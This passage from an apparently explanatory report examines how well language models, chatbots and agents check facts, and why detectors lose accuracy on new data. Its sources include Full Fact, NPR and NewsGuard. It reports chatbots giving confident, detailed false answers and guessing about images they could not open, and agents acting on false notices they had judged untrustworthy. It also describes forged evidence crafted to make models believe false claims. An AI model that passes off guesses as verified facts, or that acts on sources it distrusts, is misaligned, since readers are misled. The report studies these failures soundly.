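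Removing names also makes a claim harder to judge by any method. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2 XL, whose training text was collected up to 2017 and could not include the outcomes. It did not get worse at recognising true claims without names, so they attribute most of Qwen's drop to memory. The control is weak, though, because GPT-2 XL was already less accurate than a program that always answers "false", which left little room for a drop. Memory may also have helped in the 2025 contest, because the test claims date from 2024 and Akhtar and colleagues estimate that Qwen3's training data run to March 2025.

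### When the refuting evidence does not exist yet

Better search does not help when nobody has written a document that contradicts the claim. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a false claim that COVID-19 vaccine production could kill 500,000 sharks. No credible source had any reason to report that vaccine makers were not killing sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

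Glockner and colleagues read PolitiFact and Snopes articles on 100 false or mostly false claims and set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images. Fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the other 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. They showed that the reasoning or source behind 35 claims didn't support them, and traced 14 to unreliable sources such as satirical articles. They rejected five because no trustworthy evidence supported them, and relied on expert statements to refute the last one.

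About two-thirds of the refutations therefore depended on knowing where the claim came from, which a system can't establish by searching only for the claim's content. For example, footage of a Dutch protest against gas extraction circulated as a protest against COVID-19 measures. An accurate report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if the system has established that the claim and the report describe the same event. FEVER-style systems look for direct contradiction, which accounted for 27% of the cases.

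Once a fact-checker publishes a verdict on a claim, a system can retrieve that verdict as evidence, which can inflate test scores. Glockner and colleagues searched MultiFC, a large dataset of real claims with evidence from Google, for pages that came from fact-checkers or repeated their verdicts. They found such leaks for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. A classifier trained on the PolitiFact part of the dataset was right on 59% of the test claims with leaked evidence and 26% of the rest.

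Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC to prevent such leaks by restricting Google results to pages from before the claim, but they warned that Google's dates are sometimes wrong. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions about events that had since been settled. For 71% of the questions, the filter let through at least one page with major later information, and for 41% a page revealed the answer.

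Lu and Setiawan worked out publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence from the pages themselves. Among answers with a trustworthy date, 19% came from pages published after the claim. For 54% of 2,513 true/false claims, they found no evidence that they could date to before the claim. The 54% overstates how many claims lack earlier evidence, because Lu and Setiawan excluded every page they couldn't date, including many social media posts and paywalled articles.

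Lu and Setiawan then tested how much the later evidence helps. Qwen3-14B judged 78.2% of the claims correctly with only evidence from before the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. Most of the 6.3-point gain came from claims with no earlier evidence, where accuracy rose by 9.0 points. For claims with earlier evidence, the gain was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. On QuanTemp++, a dataset of numerical claims, later evidence made no difference, since only 4% of the evidence was late. Its creators had removed pages from more than 150 fact-checking sites and filtered searches by date, according to *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025).

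Lu and Setiawan leave open how often false claims spread before good evidence against them appears. If this is usual, better models can only improve the performance of a system restricted to what is known at the time up to a limit. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has some figures on this for 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. Human reviewers decided whether the evidence available three days before each event, on the day, and three days after was enough for a verdict. It was insufficient for 3,698 claims three days before, 1,598 on the day and 1,489 three days after.

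Those counts overstate the wait for real rumours in one way and understate it in another. They overstate it because about a third of the claims were ambiguous by design, and because evidence from before an event can rarely settle what happened in it. Reviewers could settle 2,903 claims three days afterwards, and they could already settle 96% of these on the day. The counts understate the wait because a language model wrote the claims from the news coverage, so, as in FEVER, the evidence for or against them was usually at hand. Evidence about a rumour that no news outlet has covered may take much longer to appear.

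Sometimes the right verdict also changes as evidence arrives. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook began removing posts making this claim in April 2020, then allowed them again in May 2021, when the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory was attracting serious attention. A system judging such a claim early should answer "not enough information", the kind of verdict on which the 2025 contest systems did worst. More capable models seem better at this. Xu and colleagues found that the stronger of the 22 language models they tested often recognised when early evidence could not settle a claim.

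## Language models as fact-checkers

Anyone can now ask a general-purpose chatbot whether a claim is true. The chatbot may answer from memory, search the web first, or work as an agent, planning a series of searches and using each result to choose the next.

### Memory, web search and agents

A model that answers from memory uses only information stored in its parameters during training. This usually takes a few seconds, since it needs only one pass through the model and no documents to read. The parameters hold no information about events after the training data end, but the model may still give a fluent verdict on them, with no source that a reader could check. How well it judges older claims can also depend on whether it recognises the names in them, as Lu and Setiawan found.

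With web search, the chatbot turns the question into one or more queries, adds text from the results to its prompt, and writes an answer with links. This costs more because the model has to process the results, but it is still fast. Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on X, takes a median of 59 seconds to answer when asked about a post, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). The verdict depends on what the search returns. Usmanova and colleagues found that irrelevant results can leave a model less accurate than no results. False results can reduce accuracy even more.

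An agent repeats the cycle of searching and reading until it has enough for a verdict. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, has built one for photos. His *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) includes the example of a post on X claiming that a picture of two children in a shop showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent found an earlier post of the picture, then a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops in June 2005. A single search for the claim would probably not have found that announcement, because the claim contains no reference to the Xbox.

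Agents are the slowest and most expensive of the three. Caulfield's agent checked 82 photos overnight, or about one every six minutes if it worked for eight hours and checked them one at a time. Agents also have more chances to make mistakes because they take more steps. If a check takes five steps and each goes right 95% of the time, all five go right only 77% of the time, unless the agent catches its own mistakes.

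### Fifteen models and six ratings

The largest comparison of memory and search uses PolitiFact's archive. DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek a claim and the name of whoever made it, and asked them to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information". The results cover 6,137 claims. In a further condition, the models also received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The table shows macro F1 for seven of the models, and the scores with summaries are for six summaries per claim. The search versions of the two OpenAI models are separate products.

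| Model | From memory | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |

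Nine of the 15 were standard models without reasoning or search, which scored between 0.14 and 0.32 from memory. A program that always answered "False" would have been right on 31% of the claims, more often than eight of those nine. But its macro F1 would be only 0.08, so the models' answers did contain some information about the claims. The rating scale explains part of the low scores, since even professional fact-checkers often differ by a step.

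Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps can't supply a fact that the model never learnt. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3-mini gained only 0.01 over GPT-4o, and Google's reasoning model scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart. DeVerna and colleagues report an average gain of 0.06, but this covers only the models that improved. The average across all four pairs is 0.04.

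With web search, GPT-4o gained 0.50 and GPT-4o mini 0.35, while the two Gemini models lost 0.04 or 0.05, so no single model had the moderate gain that DeVerna and colleagues describe. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers with search switched on, so it probably made little use of the web. The OpenAI models usually gave links. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim, so much of its score comes from finding a published verdict.

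Nearly 99% of the sources that the OpenAI models cited had a "Generally Credible" rating from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The mix of sources leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. DeVerna and colleagues could not tell whether the lean came from the models, the search engines or a real link between accuracy and political leaning. Whatever the cause, such a system could lose the trust of conservative readers, many of whom already think fact-checkers are biased.

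### Why the score of 0.90 mostly measures matching

For the condition with summaries, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles and added PolitiFact's rating to the end of each summary. For each test claim, a semantic search then retrieved the three, six or nine closest summaries. The summary of the claim's own article was among the top three 96% of the time and the top six 98% of the time.

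The prompt therefore contained the correct answer for nearly every claim, and the models only had to find the summary of the same claim and copy its rating. Doing this perfectly with six summaries would have given an accuracy of about 98%, but GPT-4o reached 86%. Many of its errors were on claims rated Pants on Fire. With both web search and summaries, it identified only 64% of these claims, compared with at least 93% for each of the other five ratings. The smallest Llama model scored only 0.38, even with the summaries.

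DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their reasoning. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the summaries contained the verdict as well as the evidence. A fairer test would remove the ratings and any sentence that reveals the verdict, then check whether the models reached the same verdict from the evidence. The matching was also easier than it would be on a platform, because the test claims used PolitiFact's own wording. A real post may paraphrase the claim, misspell it or put it in a picture.

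A score of 0.90 still matters to anyone who wants to recognise old claims when they recur, but it doesn't measure how well a model would do on a claim that nobody has checked.

The experiment also tested whether models decline to rate a claim when they lack evidence. The models rated about 90% of the claims. They usually gave a rating even when the right summary was missing, and users saw the same confident format whether or not the model had it.

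DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, and did not include breaking news. Evidence on newer models and newer claims comes mostly from 2026.

### Claims newer than the training data

A language model can still draw on its training data when checking a claim that appeared after that data ends. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) had six models write fact-checking articles on claims that professionals had checked in the last quarter of 2025, after the models' training data ended. Some of the articles resembled the published fact-checks so closely that the models seemed to have seen them. In four such cases, the claims were new but concerned past events or established policies, which the models could know about from older text. That knowledge helps users, but it means researchers can't rely on a claim's date to ensure that they are testing a model on recent facts.

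Models do seem weaker where the facts really are new. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Guo and colleagues' finding that models were more susceptible to misinformation about events after their training. *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, which put 3,136 prompts about news and current affairs to four widely used chatbots and had the 12,542 answers judged against experts' standards. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, 26% of answers to "evergreen" questions contained an accuracy error, compared with 44% of answers about breaking news. The figure was 45% on Iran and war powers and 27% on the economy, prices and tariffs.

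An answer counts as wrong in those rates if it contains any error, so the rates overstate how often the chatbots get a simple verdict wrong. If an answer makes ten factual statements and errors occur independently, an error in 44% of answers means that about 5.6% of statements are wrong, and an error in 26% means that about 3% are. Forum AI reported that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections were materially flawed, but its definition of a flaw includes partisan lean and links to foreign state media as well as factual errors.

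Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a different kind of failure. For ten weeks, Full Fact staff put the same questions to leading models every day, then graded the answers to 22 of the questions. None of the models repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, and many answers were accurate. But some gave an outdated policy or figure as current, and several applied the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country. In a few cases, a model's answer to the same question changed from one day to the next, which a test that uses each question once can't detect.

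### Full Fact's 39 errors

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters also routinely tested chatbots on claims they were checking. They wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing their article, then again after it appeared. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 in answers given before publication and six in answers given after.

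The list has one entry per claim, even when several models got it wrong. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, in seven. Images and video account for 27 of the 33. Several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and Grok attributed a fire near Glasgow Central Station to an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. In most errors a model accepted something false as true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

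Some of the wrong answers were very detailed. ChatGPT also put the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, naming an Israeli broadcaster, a street and a date in October 2024. Such details normally suggest that someone has done the research, so they make the error more persuasive.

Full Fact does not give the number of questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. The companies also object to the method. Full Fact used the models through developer interfaces and gave them links to social media posts instead of the image files, which OpenAI said mattered for interpreting the results. A model that can't open a link can only guess what it leads to, and some answers look like guesses. Given a link to a fake image of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro called it "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT called it a car boot sale. If they were guessing, they should have said that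 they couldn't see the picture. Google said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it repeated the questions, but Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it.

The second round of questions shows how much chatbots rely on professional fact-checkers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture was right once Full Fact's article was online, and Grok used Full Fact's work to correct itself on several other claims. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, and Grok, after withdrawing a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, said that he was not the mayor.

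### Grok's answers on X

Grok's mistakes matter more than its score suggests because many people read its public replies. *Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok about and found that 84.4% had no Community Note of any kind. Grok gave 30,390 answers about the full set, roughly thirty for every post with a displayed note. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 7,745 of 69,157 posts (11%) in a separate sample overlapped with Community Notes. Users in that sample turned to Grok mainly for verification and context.

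Grok also tells readers when it judges a post to be true, which Community Notes never does. It judged 50.7% of the queried posts to be true, weighted by likes. Community Notes contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, but X's scoring code doesn't allow such notes to appear.

These figures measure reach and speed, not accuracy. If Grok were wrong 5% of the time, this sample would contain about 1,500 wrong answers, most of them on posts with no note to contradict them. Full Fact's list suggests that the error rate is higher than 5% for pictures of breaking news. However, Full Fact tested Grok 4 through the developer interface, which may behave differently from the account that replies on X.

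### Propaganda in the search results

Web access lets chatbots read about events after their training, but it also exposes them to propaganda. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), a Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, aiming to influence chatbots more than human readers. In September 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots were giving false information about controversial topics at twice the rate of a year earlier (Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025)). Over that year, their makers had given them web access and made them decline fewer questions.

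Fewer refusals can raise the rate of false answers even if the chatbots know as much as before. If a chatbot declines 30 of 100 questions and answers 20 of the other 70 wrongly, it gives 20 false answers. If it answers all 100 with the same reliability, it gives about 29. Refusals alone could explain a doubling only if the chatbots had been declining half the questions, so poor sources probably contributed. For example, Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated report that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Several of them included links to the Pravda network.

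Chatbots resisted propaganda much better in a test from the summer of 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

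On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. An answer that missed any of these criteria failed, even if it contained a useful warning. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

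To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR used a looser measure, the share of responses that did nothing to challenge the falsehood. A search engine failed if every relevant result on the first page repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, but they varied considerably. Google's debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

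The test is small. Six chatbots each answered 30 questions, giving 180 answers, but answers about the same narrative are likely to succeed or fail together. The margin of error on a score of 75% is about 6 points if all the answers are independent and about 22 if each narrative counts as a single result. The test also used only false narratives, so it can't show how often chatbots reject true stories, and a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Google objected that the questions were rare ones and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links.

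Even so, the result is good news for people who use chatbots to check rumours. They are most likely to be misled by a story that only its inventors have written about. Morgan Wack, who worked on the study of fact-checkers' coverage, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's data, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

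### Evidence written to persuade a model

Propaganda sites mostly aim for volume, but in *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to convincing false evidence. They had GPT-4.1 turn trustworthy news articles into 4,800 false claims, from obvious falsehoods (easy) to subtle distortions (hard), and then invent evidence for each, such as expert statements or leaked reports. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove them. Seven models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows GPT-5's average ratings.

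| Evidence supplied | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| First draft | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| After one round of rewriting | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

The first drafts had almost no effect, and on the harder claims they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. Three rounds of rewriting moved GPT-5 from disbelief to belief on all but the easy claims. Across the models, belief in the false claims rose by 93% on average. Reasoning increased belief in the false claims. Qwen-turbo rated the hard claims 4.05 when it reasoned before answering and 3.36 when it didn't. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give weight to whether the material they are given is coherent, and the rewriting had made it coherent.

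People might not have done better with the same material, since human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. Anyone who reads only a convincing forgery has reason to believe it. Fact-checkers get around this by consulting other sources, for example by phoning the expert quoted, but the models in this experiment had no search and couldn't do that. The results therefore apply best to a chatbot that retrieves only the forgery, as it might for a rumour that no reliable outlet has covered.

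Wan and colleagues also tested a defence in which a second model read the evidence first and added a warning about what the evidence seemed designed to make the reader believe. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's belief in the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. Warnings by Qwen2.5-72B lowered it only to 3.51. GPT-4.1 had also written the forgeries, which may have helped it to recognise them. These results cover only false claims, and a warning that made a model suspicious of everything would do equally well on this test, so the defence also needs testing on true claims with honest evidence.

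Kanaan and colleagues found that this kind of trade-off can be large in a related task. They gave five models false notices, for instance about payments or changed schedules, along with tools for acting on them. With a warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 7% of the false notices instead of 29%, but it also carried out only 48% of genuine requests instead of 89%. In the same experiment, models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy. An agent may therefore use a source it has correctly judged unreliable, which is a reason to test its final verdict as well as its opinion of each source.

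### Do agents match professionals?

Caulfield's account is the strongest case in late 2026 that language models can work as fact-checkers. After tuning his agent on a couple of hundred examples, he gave it 82 new photos from X, a mix of authentic, fake, old and miscaptioned images, and left it to run unattended. It had nearly finished by morning. He calls the results brilliant and beyond what "even one person in a thousand could do", and he predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. The 82 checks are nearly as many as the average AFP fact-checker published in all of 2021, although AFP's were finished articles that editors had reviewed.

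Caulfield's examples support part of the claim. In the Bieber and Gomez check, a reader can look at the shelf and follow the link to the release date. The agent also showed that someone had added a red dress to a photo of the wrestler John Cena, by finding the original from a 2023 film set and matching a truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on a wall. Few people would have found either piece of evidence quickly, but a supervisor can confirm it in a minute or two. Noticing what an agent has missed is much harder. The agent couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark in images from some AI tools, so Caulfield ran that check by hand on a couple of photos.

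Caulfield, who built the agent and reviewed its checks himself, doesn't say how many of its 82 verdicts were right. Even if he had found no mistakes, the agent's true error rate could be as high as 3.6%, since an agent with that error rate would still get all 82 photos right about one time in 20. He writes that the output "requires human validation". Many of the checks also drew on older fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. Caulfield rightly says that much professional fact-checking does too, but the agent's success therefore depends partly on the people it is supposed to match.

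The chatbot tests don't refute Caulfield, because NPR and Full Fact asked off-the-shelf products a single question, whereas his agent is a specialised tool that he had spent about a month on, drawing on eight years of earlier work. He told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer if asked to look at the evidence a second time, and an agent does this routinely. The tests do give reason to worry about pictures of breaking news and stories with few reliable sources, but both are less common in a set of photos that have circulated for a long time.

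None of these tests could have shown a machine beating professionals, because they all used professionals' verdicts as the correct answers. DeVerna and colleagues graded against PolitiFact, NPR against NewsGuard's reports and Full Fact against its own articles. A fair comparison would give agents and professionals the same new claims, both true and false, and have a separate panel grade the evidence and verdicts without knowing who produced them. It would also need to be larger than Caulfield's trial. If professionals were right 95% of the time and agents 90%, a study with separate sets of claims would need about 430 claims per side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

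Until someone runs such a contest, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Caulfield's. Agents are far faster than professionals and can find evidence that most people would miss, especially for pictures that have circulated before. No one has measured how often agents are wrong, or whether they are wrong more or less often than professionals.

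## Why accuracy falls on new topics, publishers and periods

Researchers usually test a detector on items that resemble its training data. In use, it has to classify items about later events and from outlets that were not in that data. This difference, called distribution shift, explains much of the gap between test scores and performance in practice.

### What can shift

When only the content changes, the frequency of a text x, P(x), changes, but the chance that x deserves the verdict y, P(y|x), does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, a post about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 uses a term that did not appear in that sense in the training data of any detector trained in 2019, but the standards for judging its claims false are the same.

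The mix of true and false items, P(y), can also change while each class looks the same. The example detector catches 80% of misinformation and wrongly flags 10% of true items. If misinformation falls from half of the items to a tenth, both rates stay the same and accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. But MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, although the detector is no worse at telling true from false.

Finally, the verdict on the same text can change over time, which changes P(y|x). The sentence "No COVID-19 vaccine is available in Britain" was true in November 2020 and false a month later. Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) write in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* that such facts expire. Verdicts can also change when the facts don't, as happened with the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Verdicts on rumours routinely change. In PHEME, a collection of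 6,425 tweets about nine news events, a journalist marked each story true or false if it was settled by the end of the collection period, and "unverified" if it wasn't. A detector trained on those labels learns to call some stories unverified that have since been settled.

Software can detect new content by comparing old and new texts. Detecting that the verdict on a claim has changed requires someone to label new examples, because the texts may look the same.

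### How a random split leaks the answers

Most researchers split their dataset at random, putting, say, 80% of it in the training set and 20% in the test set. Posts about the same rumour can then end up in both sets, and the detector can classify a test post correctly because it has memorised a similar one from training. For a test post from a rumour with k posts, the chance that none of the others is in the training set is about 0.2^(k−1), which is 20% for a pair of posts and 0.16% for a group of five.

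Pelrine and colleagues tested simple language models in 2021 and found that some rumour collections contain words that give away the label. In Twitter16, a false tweet about Steve Jobs appears 12 times word for word and five more times with small changes, so the word "Steve" almost guarantees that a tweet there is false. None of the true tweets in Twitter15 or Twitter16 mentions Clinton or Trump, so either name rules out "true". In the political part of FakeNewsNet, the date digits in a tweet's ID were enough for a macro F1 of about 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A random split preserves these patterns in the test set, so a detector that uses them gets a high score.

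A publisher's identity leaks labels in the same way. When articles are labelled by publisher, a detector that has learned a website's house style in training can infer the label of every test article from that site.

Researchers usually guard against this by keeping everything about one event, or from one outlet or period, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Pelrine and colleagues tried this with PHEME's five largest events. RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, sorted tweets into true, false and unverified with a macro F1 of 0.88 after a random split. Trained on four events and tested on the fifth, the Charlie Hebdo attack, it got 0.29, about what guessing among three labels would give. An older system by Cheng and colleagues, which learned four related tasks at once, scored only 0.67 on the random split but 0.51 on the unseen event, so anyone choosing by the random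 split would have picked the worse detector for a new event. The held-out test covers a single event, with one run per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all nine language models did badly on it.

Rumour detection models also score lower when the data are split by date. *It's about Time* (2023) compared random and chronological splits on four collections, and every model scored higher on the random ones. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023), the best model on Twitter15 was a graph neural network, which also uses the pattern of replies and reposts. Its accuracy still fell by at least 39.4% under a chronological split, so using the pattern of spread did not prevent the drop. Some models did worse than random guessing at finding false rumours.

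Results for news articles were more mixed. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reported that performance fell sharply when no outlet appeared in both the training and test data, but found no clear relation between performance and the time gap between training and test articles within 2019. According to the paper, a longer gap or a major event such as COVID-19 might produce a different result, and a later benchmark covers both.

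### The misinfo-general benchmark

That benchmark, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated between 2017 and 2022. Verhoeven and colleagues built it from 7.2 million articles, discarding about 43%, mostly duplicates, garbled pages and material from sites that republish other people's news. They re-rated every publisher using Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run database, and counted questionable sources, conspiracy or pseudoscience sites and satire as unreliable. The final description of the benchmark appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

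Their detector is DeBERTa, a model related to BERT. They trained mainly its final layers and kept nearly all of its weights fixed. For each test, they held back one kind of article from training, about 20% of the total where they could, and compared MCC on familiar and unfamiliar articles. They repeated most tests for each of the six years and averaged the results.

| Kept out of training | MCC, familiar articles | MCC, unfamiliar articles | Change |
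|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Articles mentioning COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publishers with fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
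| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

The changes come from unrounded figures. Even the starting point of 0.46 is modest, mainly because the detector missed many articles from unreliable outlets.

### Why some shifts hurt more than others

Surprisingly, performance didn't fall on COVID-19 news, even though the pandemic brought many unfamiliar terms and the news in DeBERTa's own training text ended in February 2019. Verhoeven and colleagues think established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else. That explanation fits the labelling, which gives every article its outlet's rating. The test therefore measures whether the detector still recognises unreliable outlets when they write about the virus, not whether it can tell true statements about the virus from false ones.

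The year matters less than the −0.13 suggests. In a second, year-by-year comparison, detectors trained on a single year from 2018 to 2022 averaged 0.45 on that year and 0.40 on the others. The worst scores, from 0.26 to 0.34, all came from testing on 2017. Years that share many publishers get similar scores, so much of the apparent effect of time probably comes from which outlets the collection covered each year.

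Scores fall by about 0.1 on new topics and new publishers. Results are worse for small outlets, but the average doesn't show this because a few prolific outlets dominate the test sets. Each tenfold increase in an outlet's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by 1.91. An outlet with 1,000 training articles therefore has about 3.6 times the odds of one with ten. The paper gives this figure as 3.82 because it doubles 1.91 instead of squaring it.

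Detectors can easily recognise conspiracy sites without training on them, because these sites tend to write about distinctive subjects. Questionable sources imitate ordinary news, so a detector trained only on conspiracy sites misses them.

MCC fell by 0.37 on right-leaning publishers, partly because the share of unreliable articles changed and partly because the detector caught a smaller proportion of them. The published F1 and MCC averages allow a rough reconstruction of both changes, given that most of the errors on unreliable outlets are misses. About 13% of the familiar articles were labelled unreliable, compared with about 60% of the right-leaning ones, even though the design aimed for similar proportions. The detector caught about 46% of the unreliable articles in the familiar set and about 15% in the right-leaning set. The change in mix alone would have lowered MCC from 0.56 to about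 0.48, so most of the fall comes from unreliable right-leaning outlets not looking like the unreliable outlets that the detector had learned from.

The problem remains even when the training data includes right-leaning outlets. In a model of accuracy per publisher, the detector was typically right on 93% of articles from reliable centrist outlets and 79% of those from reliable right-leaning ones. It wrongly flagged about 21% of the reliable right-leaning articles, three times the centrist rate. A platform that acted on these verdicts would penalise reliable right-leaning journalism more often than other reliable journalism.

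The labels limit all these findings. On the rough estimate made earlier from Verhoeven and colleagues' 157 hand-checked articles, about 30% of publisher-level labels are wrong for the individual article. A perfect detector of false articles, graded against such labels, would have an MCC of only

(133 × 570 − 30 × 267) / √(163 × 837 × 400 × 600) ≈ 0.37,

which is less than DeBERTa's 0.46. If unreliable outlets publish twice as much misinformation as that small sample suggests, the figure rises to 0.66. Either way, part of DeBERTa's score may come from recognising types of outlet. It rarely identifies individual ones. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same model to name the publisher, it managed an MCC of only 0.18.

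The ratings also come from a single source with an American point of view, cover only English-language articles and date from October 2024. The benchmark can therefore measure changes in content and, less deliberately, in the mix of articles, but not changes in what counts as misinformation.

### From one dataset to another

Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, tested twelve methods on ten English datasets, including ISOT, a version of LIAR, a COVID-19 collection and a small one about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame. Each dataset has its own subject, sources, period and labelling rules, so moving between them changes everything at once. They ran four tests:

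- training and testing on the same dataset
- training on one dataset and testing on each of the others
- training on 100 fake and 100 real items from each of the ten, then testing on the rest
- training on nine datasets and testing on the tenth

The table shows median F1 scores. MERMAID is a detector designed to work across subjects, and Qwen3-32B is a general language model that received only an instruction.

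| Model | Same dataset | A different dataset | 200 items from each | Nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| MERMAID | – | – | 0.67 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

(For the last test, the published scores of BERT and of a word-count classifier are identical on all ten datasets. That is almost certainly a copying error, so the table leaves both out.)

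DeBERTa loses nearly all its advantage over guessing when it is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. In the most extreme case, DeBERTa trained on ISOT scored 1.00 on ISOT's own test set but averaged 0.47 on the other collections of general news.

Some of the loss comes from differences in how datasets define misinformation. Two of the datasets count satire as real, and LIAR's six ratings had to be merged into two. Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without the satire collections and found the same pattern. They also attribute some of the loss to genre, arguing that models trained on articles work better on other articles than on short posts. DeBERTa's results support this only weakly, since its average score was higher within the genre for six of the ten training sets and lower for the other four.

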